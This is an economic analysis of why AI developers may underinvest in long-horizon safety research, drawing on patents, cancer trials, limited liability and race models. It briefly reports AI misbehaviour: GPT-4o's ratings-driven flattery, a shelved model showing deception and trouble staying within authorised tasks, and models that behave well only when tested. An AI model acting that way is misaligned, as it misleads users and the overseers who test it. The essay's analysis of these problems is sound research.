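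*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* applies similar reasoning to hallucinations, the false statements that language models present as fact. These errors discourage customers from using AI for important work, so a developer that eliminated them would win business from its competitors. Developers have good commercial reasons to work on any frequent fault that customers notice. These reasons are much weaker for rare catastrophes, which may never occur while the current managers are in charge and may harm people who aren't customers.

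RLHF is weaker evidence that profit-seeking firms will invent such methods. In 2017 OpenAI was a nonprofit funded by donations, and DeepMind was a loss-making subsidiary of Google's parent company. Commercial incentives better explain why developers refined the technique after 2020 than why anyone tried it in the first place. This is roughly the division of labour that Nelson recommended, in which institutions that don't need to make a profit do the early research and those that do handle later development.

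In his 1959 paper, Nelson assumed that basic researchers work with little interest in practical uses, but his own study of the transistor changed his mind. William Shockley's team at Bell Laboratories built a semiconductor amplifier that worked, but not in the way they had predicted. Shockley then developed new theory to explain it, for which he won a Nobel Prize. By 2006 Nelson thought that most modern science was in fields with practical aims, where efforts to understand things and efforts to build them help each other. If AI safety is such a field, some fundamental safety research will come out of product work, as engineers try to understand why a deployed model misbehaves. Product work is least likely to produce research on faults that models don't yet have.

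It isn't clear how much of the safety research society needs is of this last kind. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes RLHF and its successors as marginal improvements to established techniques, and says that building systems that are safe by design would need scientific breakthroughs. It leaves open what mix of the two will be necessary. As signs that developers neglect catastrophic risks, it cites hurried tests for dangerous capabilities and OpenAI's closure of the team that worked on controlling superhuman systems. The closure alone doesn't show how much research stopped, since the staff may have continued it in other teams.

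The same article cites a survey in which 70% of machine learning researchers wanted safety research to have more priority or much more. The survey used two descriptions of safety research, one of which included biased AI decisions as an example. With that example, about as many respondents wanted more priority, but fewer wanted much more. The article interprets this to mean that respondents considered catastrophic risks especially neglected, but they may instead have thought bias less important. Either way, these are opinions about priorities rather than estimates of what more money would achieve.

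Scores on safety tests offer another way to identify work that firms would do anyway. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety scores with general ability across dozens of language models. It measured general ability as the weighted average of ordinary knowledge and reasoning tests that best accounted for the differences between the models. Scores for truthfulness and knowledge of ethics rose strongly with general ability, but scores for social bias and resistance to manipulation did not. On a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, models with greater general ability were more dangerous.

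A grant to raise the benchmark scores that correlated with capability would mostly pay for progress that was coming anyway. But the correlations are an incomplete guide to what deserves funding. They come from models that are more than two years old, and developers had already given many of those models safety training, which may have hidden or created some of the patterns. A benchmark can also be independent of capability because it measures nothing important.

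Commercial feedback can work against safety as well as for it. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made its GPT-4o model excessively flattering, and withdrew it within days. The company traced part of the problem to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had rewarded the flattery. But users could also see the flattery and complain, so OpenAI had a strong reason to fix it quickly. Users would be much less likely to notice a model that behaved well in conversation but misled the people who tested it.

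## Payoffs that are distant and uncertain

Research on faults that today's models don't yet have may take years to pay off, if it ever does. Economists give three reasons why firms might neglect such research even when it is worth doing. Firms may discount future income more heavily than society should. They may avoid risks that society could spread over many people. And their legal protection may run out before a slow project earns anything. Each reason holds only under its own conditions, although people often call all three "short-termism".

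### When delay and risk cause underinvestment

A long wait is not in itself a market failure. Society also prefers to have benefits sooner, so it too should turn down some slow projects. Discounting causes underinvestment only when the firm's rate is higher than society's, and only for projects that are worth their cost at society's rate but not at the firm's. If a firm keeps all of a project's value, then each dollar the project is worth to society today is worth

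((1 + society's rate) ÷ (1 + firm's rate))^years

to the firm. At the rates of 3% and 15% used in the worked example, that is 72 cents if the payoff comes after three years, 33 cents after ten and 11 cents after twenty. If the two rates were equal, it would be a full dollar however long the wait.

A project's expected value already accounts for a low chance of success, so that low chance is not a market failure either. Risk-averse investors demand extra return on top of this, as when a firm requires 15% because it can't afford a 70% chance of losing its money. An investor who funded ten independent projects with those odds would face less than a 3% chance that all ten would fail. In 1970 Kenneth Arrow and Robert Lind argued that a government can almost ignore such risks if the returns don't rise and fall with the rest of the economy, because each taxpayer bears only a tiny share of the risk.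 Shareholders can spread risk in much the same way by owning many companies. Risk therefore causes underinvestment mainly when the person deciding can't spread it, as with a manager whose career depends on one project.

That argument applies to the risk that safety research fails, but not to the harm the research is meant to prevent, because a severe AI accident could hurt most taxpayers at once. Research that pays off in that situation works like insurance, which is a reason for society to value it above its expected return.

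Patent expiry causes underinvestment when the patent term starts before sales do and rivals can copy the product as soon as the term ends. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and drug companies nearly always file before they test a drug on patients. If the tests take 18 years, the company gets two years of protected sales, which may be too few to justify the investment even if the company values future profits as much as present ones.

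Budish, Roin and Williams (2013), in *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?*, combined impatience and patent expiry in one formula. Let δ be the weight that society gives to next year relative to this year, allowing for the chance that the product becomes obsolete. An impatient firm gives next year the smaller weight ηδ. Let L be the number of years from invention to sale, and P the length of the patent. The firm's years of protected sales, as the firm values them today, are then this fraction of the product's whole useful life, as society values it:

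(1 − δ) ÷ (1 − ηδ) × (η^L − η^P × δ^(P − L))

If the firm is as patient as society (η = 1) and patents never expire, the fraction is 100% for both fast and slow projects. The table below uses illustrative weights of 0.95 for society and 0.90 for the impatient firm.

| What separates the firm from society | Sales start after 3 years | Sales start after 18 years |
|---|---|---|
| Impatience, with a patent that never expires | 43% | 19% |
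| A 20-year patent, with a patient firm | 58% | 10% |
| Both | 35% | 4% |

Either problem makes slow projects look worse to the firm than they are. Together they nearly eliminate its incentive to pursue them, because the patent leaves only a few years of sales and the impatient firm gives those distant years little weight.

### Cancer trials as a test

To sell a cancer drug in the United States, a company usually has to show that patients who take it live longer. Researchers must wait until enough patients have died for a difference to be clear, which takes much longer when the cancer is at an early stage. Budish and colleagues compare two prostate cancer trials published in 2011. A biotechnology company paid for a three-year trial in patients whose cancer had already spread. The National Cancer Institute, a government agency, paid for an 18-year trial in patients whose cancer was still confined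 to the prostate.

To find out whether this was typical, they matched a registry of cancer trials from 1973 to 2011 with survival records for 201 combinations of cancer type and stage. About 10% of patients whose cancer had spread survived for five years, and nearly 12,000 trials were open to them. About 70% of patients with localised cancer survived that long, but only about 6,000 trials were open to them. Fewer than 500 trials aimed to prevent cancer. Overall, each increase of 10 percentage points in the five-year survival rate was associated with about 8.7% fewer trials.

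Companies may have had good reasons for this, since early cancers could be scientifically harder to treat or patients might be less eager for new drugs. Blood cancers offered a way to test these explanations, because for leukaemias and lymphomas American regulators accept a surrogate endpoint, an early measure that stands in for survival. This one is based on blood cell counts and bone marrow tests, so a trial need not last longer just because patients live longer. Regulators relied on surrogates for 92% of the blood cancer drugs in the sample and 53% of the others.

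Blood cancers with higher survival rates did not have fewer trials. Blood cancers had 112% more trials than other cancers with the same survival rate. IFP, an American think tank, describes this as 112% more private investment, but the count includes publicly funded trials. The deadliest blood cancers, however, had about as many trials as other equally deadly cancers. This supports the explanation based on delay, because an early measure saves little time when patients die quickly. If blood cancers had more trials only because they were easier to study, the deadliest ones should have had more too.

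A patient society would also run more trials if trials were shorter, so the blood cancer comparison can't show that companies underinvest in slow research. Budish and colleagues therefore compared private with public funding. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were about 8.6% fewer publicly funded trials and about 13% fewer privately funded ones. Of roughly 120 trials with a known sponsor that lasted over 20 years, essentially all had public funding. All six drugs that regulators had approved to prevent cancer relied on either a surrogate endpoint or publicly funded trials.

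The funding comparison has weaknesses. About half the trials had no recorded sponsor. Public agencies may also have been supporting research that companies did not fund, in which case patience explains only part of the difference between them. Many public trials test new uses for drugs that companies have already developed, so what public agencies study may partly depend on what companies chose to develop.

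Another objection comes from *Research Priorities and Resource Allocation in the Investigation of New Drugs*, which found that companies mainly sponsored trials in breast, lung, prostate and colorectal cancer. For three of these, at least 72% of patients survive five years even at stage III, when the disease is fairly advanced. The article presents this as contradicting the earlier study, but it compares cancers of different organs, not stages of the same cancer. Companies could choose breast cancer for its many patients and still prefer to test drugs on the sickest. Budish and colleagues adjusted for the number of patients, and the pattern held when they compared stages of the same cancer.

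They also estimated the years of life lost to the delays. Between 1973 and 2003, survival improved more for blood cancers than for other cancers, except among the deadliest. If the other cancers had improved as blood cancers did, their five-year survival rates in 2003 would have been 13.2 percentage points higher on average, and each patient would have lived about 1.07 years longer on average. For Americans diagnosed in 2003 alone, that is about 890,000 life-years, worth $89 billion at $100,000 each, with a 95% confidence interval from $7 billion to $172 billion.

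The American Economic Association's *Are there "missing" cancer drugs?* (2015) describes the gap in survival as a sign of missing innovation. Budish and colleagues warn that the gap does not measure the damage done by impatience or patents, because even an ideal funder would have achieved more with faster trials. They also could not tell how much of the companies' behaviour came from impatience and how much from patents. If it was mostly patents, the study is weak evidence that AI developers are too impatient.

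### Patience and risk in AI investment

Patents matter little for oversight methods, which developers mostly publish or keep secret. But secrecy also protects a method for only a limited time, starting at discovery. If a method leaks after two years and the models that need it are five years away, the developer that paid for it has no head start when it becomes useful. A capabilities result, by contrast, can go into the next model before rivals have copied it.

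Developers' spending on computing shows that they will take enormous risks. By 10 November 2026, Anthropic had promised to pay $900.9 billion, mostly for computing (EconoTimes, *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045*, 2026). About $452 billion is due by the end of 2030, and nearly all the rest between 2031 and 2045. Anthropic will owe much of the money whether or not it uses the computers, while many of its customers can leave with little or no notice (Kahn, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, 2026). The company had about $131 billion on hand (Mowshowitz, *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, 2026), which would cover less than two years of payments at the first year's rate of $70.7 billion. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that the company plans for growth near the 10th percentile of what it expects, so that it can still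 pay if demand disappoints.

The companies that build the data centres are also betting on demand that may not appear. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) uses company guidance to put the expected 2026 capital investments of Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft at $720 billion to $740 billion. Forecasts collected in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* put such spending above $1 trillion a year from 2027 to 2030. With this much money available for uncertain projects, a general dislike of risk can't explain why safety research gets so little.

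The commitments are weaker evidence of patience, because an investor can start earning returns early in a long contract. Computers earn revenue once they are running, and Anthropic currently takes in more than two dollars of revenue for every dollar it spends on computing infrastructure. If an asset earns the same amount every year for 15 years, an investor who discounts at 15% gets 57% of its value from the first five years. A safety project that pays only in year ten returns nothing in those years. The same investor could sensibly sign a contract that runs to 2045 and refuse to fund the research.

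A company confident of needing computing capacity may also sign for many years just to save money. Anthropic told investors that comparable computing costs significantly more under short-term commitments than under its multi-year ones, as Rijo reported. Some contracts also commit the buyer to less than their total value. Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX nearly $45 billion over three years, but either side can leave on 90 days' notice, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026). At $1.25 billion a month, the notice period would cost Anthropic about $3.75 billion.

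Anthropic's research budget is better evidence that the company will wait for a return. In the first half of 2026, it spent $9.7 billion on computing and infrastructure to develop future models, about four times the $2.4 billion it spent to serve customers. But those models may reach the market within months, and customers will pay for them.

An AI developer's legal form could make it more patient. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance its shareholders' financial interests against its stated purpose, which includes "the long-term benefit of humanity". This duty allows spending on slow research but sets no minimum. Selling shares to the public could have the opposite effect. Studies summarised in *A double-edged sword* found that managers cut research to meet short-term earnings targets. Anthropic's founders plan to keep 50.1% of the shareholder vote, which should partly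 protect them from that pressure.

### If very capable AI arrives soon

All of this assumes that the payoff from safety research is far away, which may be wrong. The head of AI safety grantmaking at Coefficient Giving thinks AI that transforms society could arrive within a few years, citing rapid technical progress and the revenue growth of leading developers. On 2 November 2026 Anthropic warned investors that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of AI dramatically accelerating AI progress. Eight days later it said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed in current ones.

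If the systems that need better oversight are three years away, impatience explains much less of the funding gap. Even a firm that discounts at 15% a year would value each dollar of benefit at about 66 cents today. But it would still ignore most of the benefit if it came from preventing harm to people outside the company, so short timelines barely reduce the problem of appropriability.

They also weaken the case for slow research, since a result that arrives after the systems it was meant for may be useless to everyone. A project's value to society must therefore be multiplied by the chance that it finishes in time. The ten-year project in the worked example costs $10 million and would be worth $44.6 million to society, so it needs at least a 22% chance of finishing in time to be worthwhile.

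The project's chance of finishing in time depends on the whole forecast for very capable AI, not only on the most likely arrival date. Two forecasts can both give roughly even odds that such AI arrives within three years, yet lead to opposite funding decisions. If the AI has a 20% chance of arriving in each year that it has not yet arrived, the project has an 11% chance of finishing in time, and even a perfectly patient society should turn it down. If there is a 50% chance that the AI arrives within three years, and otherwise it takes at least fifteen, the project is worth $22.3 million and society should fund it.

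Advice drawn from the cancer study can also be wrong when research has a deadline. Budish and colleagues showed that, under some simplifying assumptions, a government with a fixed budget should give larger subsidies to slower projects, because a slow project has to be especially valuable before a firm will consider it. Their model allows for products gradually becoming obsolete, but not for a date after which a whole line of research may stop mattering.

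Funders who are unsure when transformative AI will arrive can support work suited to different timelines. Coefficient Giving has one team that plans for its arrival within a few years, while its other AI teams hedge across timelines. It still funds theory, including $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that works on rigorous alignment research, and an initial $10 million to help the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman start an institute that will encourage top mathematicians to work on AI safety. Hedging makes most sense for work that extra money can't speed up later. If very capable AI turns out to be fifteen years away, a ten-year project would have to start within the next five years to be ready in time.

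Another argument for funding slow work is that AI can now do part of it, so alignment theory, the mathematical and conceptual side of safety research, might take much less time than it used to. If AI could do four fifths of the ten-year project ten times as fast, and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 2.8 years. If very capable AI had a 20% chance of arriving each year, the project's chance of finishing before it arrived would rise from 11% to 54%. The gain depends heavily on how much of the work still needs people. If AI could speed up only half of the work, the project would take 5.5 years and have a 29% chance of finishing in time.

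Formal proofs are good candidates for automation because software can check every step. Deciding whether a theorem applies to real AI systems is harder to automate. For instance, the guarantee for debate assumes optimal play, and a proof checker can't verify whether trained models will play that way. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith drew a similar distinction in 2025 between experimental alignment research, which people can evaluate fairly well, and conceptual research, where they often disagree about what counts as progress.

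Sceptics object that using AI for this research assumes part of the problem is already solved. To rely on an AI system's alignment research, people must be able to check the work of a system they don't yet trust, which is what oversight research is supposed to make possible. Formal proofs largely avoid this difficulty, but most other work does not.

They also point out that AI speeds up capabilities research. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as a business plan that depends on AI improving AI, with a warning that the company will lose to its rivals if it doesn't achieve this. If capabilities and safety research speed up by the same factor, the time available for safety work shrinks as much as the time it needs, so safety gains nothing. AI therefore improves the odds for theory only if it speeds up theory more than capabilities research, or if funders give theory a larger share of the AI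 labour.

A third objection is that funders should wait, because a dollar will buy far more research once AI can do most of it. Coefficient Giving, however, considers money worth more today than in two years, because organisations need time to hire and plan. The objection is strongest for routine proofs, which AI could later produce quickly, and weaker for training people who can pose the right problems and judge the answers, which takes years whatever AI can do.

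### Shortening the wait with early measures

When regulators accepted an early measure for blood cancer drugs, companies learned sooner whether a drug worked, although the research became no easier to own or sell. Budish and colleagues estimated that each one-year reduction in delay increases research investment by 7% to 23%. A comparable measure in AI safety would be a test on today's models that reliably predicts whether a method will work on later ones. With such a test, a developer or outside funder could reward long-horizon research within a year or two, before the systems that the research is meant for exist.

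Finding a good measure can itself be slow and unprofitable. The Framingham Heart Study, which the American government has funded for decades, established that high blood pressure and high LDL cholesterol are major risk factors for heart disease. Later trials confirmed that both could serve as early measures, so companies could test heart drugs without waiting years for patients to have heart attacks. No single company had much reason to pay for the study, because its competitors could use the results.

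A poor measure can send research in the wrong direction. *Surrogate endpoints for oncology drug approvals* (Brooks, Campone and colleagues, 2017) describes an analysis of 54 cancer drug approvals from 2008 to 2012, two thirds of which relied on surrogate endpoints. After a median of 4.4 years, only 14% of the drugs approved that way, or about five, had been shown to lengthen patients' lives. Some of the others may work without anyone having proved it. But their makers could sell them in the meantime, which rewards companies for improving the surrogate whether or not patients live longer.

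The time saved can also be modest. *Estimation of Study Time Reduction Using Surrogate End Points* examined American cancer drug approvals from 2006 to 2017. According to the medical news site the limbic, it found that measuring survival without the cancer getting worse, instead of overall survival, would shorten a study by an average of 11 months. That is a small gain for a large loss of certainty, whereas in early-stage cancer a good surrogate could save a decade or more.

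Some early measures for AI safety are possible now. Researchers could use today's models to predict how well an oversight method will work on the next generation, publish the prediction, and check it when that generation arrives. Several correct predictions in a row would justify some confidence in the method. They would justify less confidence for models so capable that humans can't tell whether their answers are right, because nobody could then score the oversight method either. The prediction would also be too optimistic if a model recognised the test and behaved well only while it lasted. Many existing safety scores track general ability, and a useful measure would have to do more than that.

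Medicine has a partial safeguard that AI safety funders could copy. When American regulators approve a drug early based on an uncertain surrogate measure, they require a further study of whether patients benefit, and they can withdraw the drug if the study fails to show that they do. A safety funder could pay part of the money for a good early score and the rest once the method has worked on a more capable model.

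## Harm that falls on others, and competition between developers

With a reliable early test, a developer would learn sooner whether a safety method worked. But the developer would still judge the method by its own gains and losses, even though most of the damage from a serious AI failure would fall on other people.

Harm to people other than the developer and its customers distinguishes safety research from capabilities research more sharply than leakage or delay does. Capabilities results also leak, and some take years or fail, but a developer can charge for a more capable model because most of the people who benefit from it are customers. If a model helps a terrorist make a weapon or escapes its developer's control, many of the victims will never have bought anything from the developer. They would benefit from research that prevented the disaster, but the developer can't charge them for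 it. The International AI Safety Report 2026 lists market failures among the obstacles to managing AI risks, because developers don't bear all the costs of the harm and competition rewards speed.

The argument covers only harm to outsiders, since developers already have commercial reasons to fix faults that their own customers notice.

### What a developer can lose

Under limited liability, a company's shareholders can lose only what they invested. Once the company has paid out everything it owns, its remaining victims get nothing.

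Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion is considering a project that would cut the chance of a $50 trillion disaster by 0.1 percentage points. The project is worth 0.001 × $50 trillion, or $50 billion, to society. The developer can lose no more than its own value, so the project is worth at most 0.001 × $1 trillion, or $1 billion, to the developer. That is 2% of the benefit to society. Neither more patience nor better protection for the developer's discoveries would raise that share.

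The economist Steven Shavell analysed this situation in his 1986 paper "The Judgment Proof Problem". People who can't pay for all the harm they might cause treat any harm greater than their assets as if it equalled their assets. They therefore take too little care and take up dangerous activities too readily.

Limited liability gives a developer even less reason to pay for containing a disaster than for preventing one. Suppose the disaster has a 1% chance of happening, and another project would halve the damage to $25 trillion without making the disaster any less likely. Society would gain an expected $250 billion, but the developer would gain nothing because it would lose its whole $1 trillion either way.

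None of this proves that developers turn down the prevention project. A self-interested developer should still fund any project that achieves the same reduction in risk for less than $1 billion, which would pay for at least a year of Anthropic's internal safety computing, on the estimates given earlier. Limited liability explains a funding gap only for projects that cost between $1 billion and $50 billion for each 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk.

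The calculation also leaves out people's other reasons to avoid a disaster. A developer's managers would have to live through it, and a pension fund with shares in thousands of companies would lose money on most of them. But the pension fund doesn't choose the developer's research projects, and the managers may believe that a less careful rival will cause the disaster if they don't develop the technology first.

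### Racing to be first

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models that belief as a race between teams to build the first powerful AI. Each team has an ability c, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI then works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works. The number e measures enmity, so at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

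Take the case where no team knows anybody's ability, including its own. If one of n teams lowers its safety by a small amount, its chance of winning rises by that amount divided by µ, and winning instead of losing to a rival is worth s × e. The extra risk matters to the team only if it wins, which happens one time in n. Teams stop cutting precautions when the gain equals the cost:

s × e ÷ µ = 1 ÷ n, so s = µ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

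Adding rivals reduces safety, because each team is less likely to win and therefore less likely to suffer from its own recklessness. Safety increases when rivals are friendlier to one another, and when µ is high, which makes skill matter more than cutting corners.

The chance of disaster also depends on what the teams know. The table applies Armstrong and colleagues' formulas to teams with maximum enmity, in a race where ability can vary by twice as much as a team could gain by dropping every precaution (µ = 2).

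| What each team knows | Chance of disaster with two teams | Chance of disaster with five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Information makes the race more dangerous because teams can use it to judge when taking risks will help. A team that knows it is weak can win only by cutting precautions, and a leader that sees a rival close behind has to cut its own. If skill matters a great deal and teams know only their own ability, though, extra teams can reduce the danger slightly, because a weak and reckless team is then less likely to win.

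The percentages come from a very simple model. It has no customers or laws, each team chooses only once, and only the winner can cause a disaster. It also assumes that every precaution slows a team down. The model shows how competition can make careful people less careful, but not how much it has done so among today's developers.

People behave somewhat like this in the laboratory. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants chose unsafe development more often when they were behind and also responded to their opponent's last move, though their stakes were nothing like a developer's. Theory doesn't always predict that the one behind will be reckless. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) studied rival states and found that a moderately hostile laggard would leave a risky technology unused unless it caught up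 with the leader.

Developers' leaders have described their problem as one of coordination. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said. Dario Amodei agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement would be very hard to reach. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) begins with this exchange and models two firms that can each stop permanently. When the danger is high relative to the profit from going further, each firm wants to stop if and only if the other does. If each can see immediately that the other has stopped, there is a limit to how far they go. If each takes long enough to find out, neither may ever stop, and disaster becomes certain.

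Openness therefore helps here, whereas it did harm in the 2013 model. Knowing that a rival is strong gives a firm a reason to hurry, but unlike in the 2013 model, these firms can respond to each other, so a firm that sees a rival stop also has a reason to stop.

Firms with limited liability may still choose to slow down rather than race. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that would lose only their own future profits in a disaster and can vary their speed as safety knowledge advances. If the danger is low, they race. If it is high enough, slowing down is the only stable outcome among those in which firms respond to current conditions, which are the paper's main focus. At levels of danger in between, the firms may race or slow down, depending on what each expects the other to do. But society would lose far more than the two firms' profits, so there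 is likely to be a range of risks at which the firms race and everybody else would want them to slow down.

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, Gan (2026) tries to separate the effect of competition from that of shared harm. In the model, three developers choose how much computing to devote to capabilities research while AI goes from automating machine learning engineering to surpassing human scientists in every field. If they race, this period lasts 18 months and the chance of catastrophe is 75%. A common rule that maximised their joint profits would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance to 6%.

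Gan compares how much each extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a developer will accept it. The measure is cumulative hazard, which adds up the monthly rate of catastrophe over the whole period. Under the common rule, a reduction of 0.25 percentage points is enough. A racing developer requires

3 × 0.25 + 7.5 × 2 × 0.5 = 8.25 percentage points.

The 3 × 0.25 reflects both impatience and the fact that each of the three developers counts only a third of the hazard its speed adds. The remaining 7.5 points come from competition for a commercial prize. Each month gained improves a developer's odds against each of its two rivals by 7.5%, and the prize is half of what is at stake, so the contribution is 2 × 7.5 × 0.5 = 7.5 points.

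If speed no longer helped anyone win the prize, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 12%. If speed still helped but each developer took into account all the risk it created, the chance would fall from 75% to 33%. The two causes reinforce each other, so removing either one would eliminate more than half of the risk.

These numbers illustrate the mechanism but don't measure it, because Gan set the strength of the competition to make the developers race at a speed chosen beforehand. The common rule also ignores losses to people outside the three companies, so the full externality is larger than the model's. The model also fixes safety research at 5% of computing, so it explains why developers leave so little time for safety research, but not directly why they spend so little on it.

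### When cheaper safety leads to more risk

Competition could also waste part of what a funder spends on safety research. Drivers with better brakes may drive faster, an effect economists call risk compensation. Robert Trager and four co-authors applied the idea to AI in a 2022 working paper. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* explains their argument and introduces an interactive version of the model.

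Suppose each unit of performance adds 1 percentage point to the risk of disaster, and a developer will tolerate a risk of 2%, so it builds a system with a performance of 2. A breakthrough in safety research then halves the risk at every level of performance. If the developer builds the same system, the risk falls to 1%. But it can now reach a performance of 4 at the old risk of 2%. If its rivals are doing so, it probably will too, and the research will have raised performance without reducing the risk.

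This happens only if developers were holding back. If nobody can build a system with a performance above 3, the developer in the example stops there and the risk falls to 1.5%. For a reckless developer that was already at 3, the risk falls from 3% to 1.5%, because it cannot raise performance any further. Safety research may therefore help most where developers care least about safety. When developers are cautious, a small advance may achieve little, and only a large one is sure to reduce the risk.

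Modeling Cooperation considers it very unlikely that a safety advance would increase total risk, since that requires some restrictive assumptions. A reader commenting on *Notes on risk compensation* doubts that developers are holding back at all. If they are already going as fast as they can, safety research can't speed them up and is simply good.

In Gan's racing model, developers respond to better safety research by racing faster, which cancels part of the benefit. If safety research became 25% more effective and developers kept the same speed, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. Instead, developers raise the share of their computing that they use for capabilities research from 50% to 61%, and the chance falls only to 66%. Faster racing cancels 26% to 34% of the benefit from the larger improvements that Gan tried, but the safety research is still well worth having.

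In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by contrast, faster progress in safety makes firms more likely to slow down together, because they can profitably advance at the speed of safety knowledge without taking any risk. But the model assumes that this progress is free and arrives at a fixed rate, so it doesn't address who would pay for it. Risk compensation is best treated as reducing the value of safety research. The size of the reduction depends on how much developers hold back, and nobody has measured that well.

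Cheap computing power can have a similar effect. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, let developers divide their computing between performance and safety, with

performance = B × (performance computing)^β
safety = A × (safety computing)^α ÷ performance^θ,

where safety means the odds of avoiding a disaster and θ measures how much harder a more capable system is to make safe. Doubling both kinds of computing multiplies safety by 2^(α − θβ). If α and β are both 0.5 and θ is 1.5, the odds of avoiding a disaster fall by 16%. If θ is 0.5, they rise by 19%.

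In the model, giving a careful developer cheap computing makes everyone safer if the subsidy is large enough to put it far ahead, since it can then win the race and still spend heavily on precautions. But subsidizing a developer that is only slightly more careful than its rivals often reduces safety.

### Buyers who want reliable models

Preventing many kinds of failure wins customers, but all these models treat safety as a cost that wins none. Jensen and colleagues acknowledge that θ could be low or even negative where only safe products sell, as with self-driving cars. A business that offers an AI system to its own customers will also pay more for one that doesn't damage its reputation.

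Tsoy works this case out for a supply chain in which one company provides a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider decides how much safety training to do, then negotiates a fee with each business. The businesses do further safety training of their own and compete for customers. Accidents, such as a chatbot giving bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, add to a business's costs, so its cost per sale is

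a + b ÷ (k + n^ρ)^β.

Here a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, b is the size of the penalty for poor training, k is the business's own safety training and n is the provider's. The exponent ρ is below 1 because the provider's general training is less relevant to travel than an agency's own data. The exponent β sets how quickly accidents become rarer as training increases.

An agency that has fewer accidents has lower costs, and it takes customers from the others. The agency counts those customers as a gain, but for the industry as a whole they have only moved. Competing businesses therefore do more safety training than would maximise their combined profit. In Tsoy's model, an agency's profit is more sensitive to its own costs than the industry's profit is, by a factor of

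(2 + γ(m − 2)) ÷ (2 − γ),

where m is the number of businesses and γ runs from 0, when their products are unrelated, to 1, when they are identical. For five businesses with γ = 0.5, the factor is about 2.3. If β is 1, safety training rises with the square root of this factor, so each chatbot gets 53% more of it than would be best for the industry's profit.

Training can exceed the level that is best for the industry and still fall short of what is best for society. With the same numbers, it is about 3% below the level that would be best for businesses and customers together, even before counting the direct harm of accidents to customers. With eight or more businesses, it would exceed that level.

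The incentive to take customers from rivals also drives the race in Gan's model, where it makes developers faster because the prize goes to whoever arrives early. In Tsoy's model, it makes businesses safer because accidents raise their costs. Competition encourages whatever buyers reward, so its effect on safety depends on whether buyers can see the danger and would suffer from it themselves.

The provider is in a weaker position. Its safety training helps every business at once, but each one negotiates separately, and the provider gets only part of what the training is worth to them. Under subscription pricing, with ρ at 0.5 and half of the surplus going to the provider, it does only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the whole chain's profit. The businesses would gain by jointly paying it to do more, but they can't do this when each negotiates separately.

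Even then, the chatbots may be no less safe. As long as the businesses do some training of their own, they make up for whatever the provider leaves out. The loss is that five agencies pay for work that one provider could have done more cheaply. If the provider does so much that the businesses add nothing, competition pushes its investment up while bargaining pushes it down, so it can invest too much or too little.

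A travel agency can't make up for missing research on how to oversee a system more capable than its overseers. Tsoy explicitly leaves out catastrophic risks and studies smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. More use also produces more of these errors, so buyers soon find out which models make them. No model on the market has caused a catastrophe, so buyers can't use past catastrophes to choose between models.

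Commercial incentives may still support more long-horizon safety research than they used to. As businesses give AI agents longer tasks, they need agents that stay within their instructions and report honestly on what they have done, which are also goals of long-horizon safety research. But buyers will pay for improvements only until an agent seems reliable. They can't easily distinguish a trustworthy agent from one that behaves well only when it might be checked, and the difference may not matter to them until agents are far more capable.

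### What developers did in 2026

Developers' decisions in 2026 provide some evidence of what they will give up for safety. In February, Anthropic loosened its 2023 pledge not to train more capable models without adequate safety measures. The new policy called for a delay only if the company believed both that it was leading the field and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. Its chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told *Time* that stopping while competitors carried on wouldn't help anyone.

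*Racing to Ruin* predicts this behaviour when a firm doesn't expect its rivals to stop. Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers by keeping its old pledge, and it was unwilling to promise to accept that. But the pledge was about when to train models, so dropping it doesn't show that the company cut its safety research.

In September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported that the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, and that *The Wall Street Journal* had described more deception and trouble staying within authorised tasks. OpenAI gave up sales of a finished product, but the loss was limited because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November. Business customers would have noticed both faults, so Tsoy's account, in which buyers want reliable models, explains the decision at least as well as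 concern for outsiders does.

Anthropic's decision in November is harder to explain by customer demand. The company postponed the start of training its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve the model's alignment and better protect its weights. Amodei said that no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

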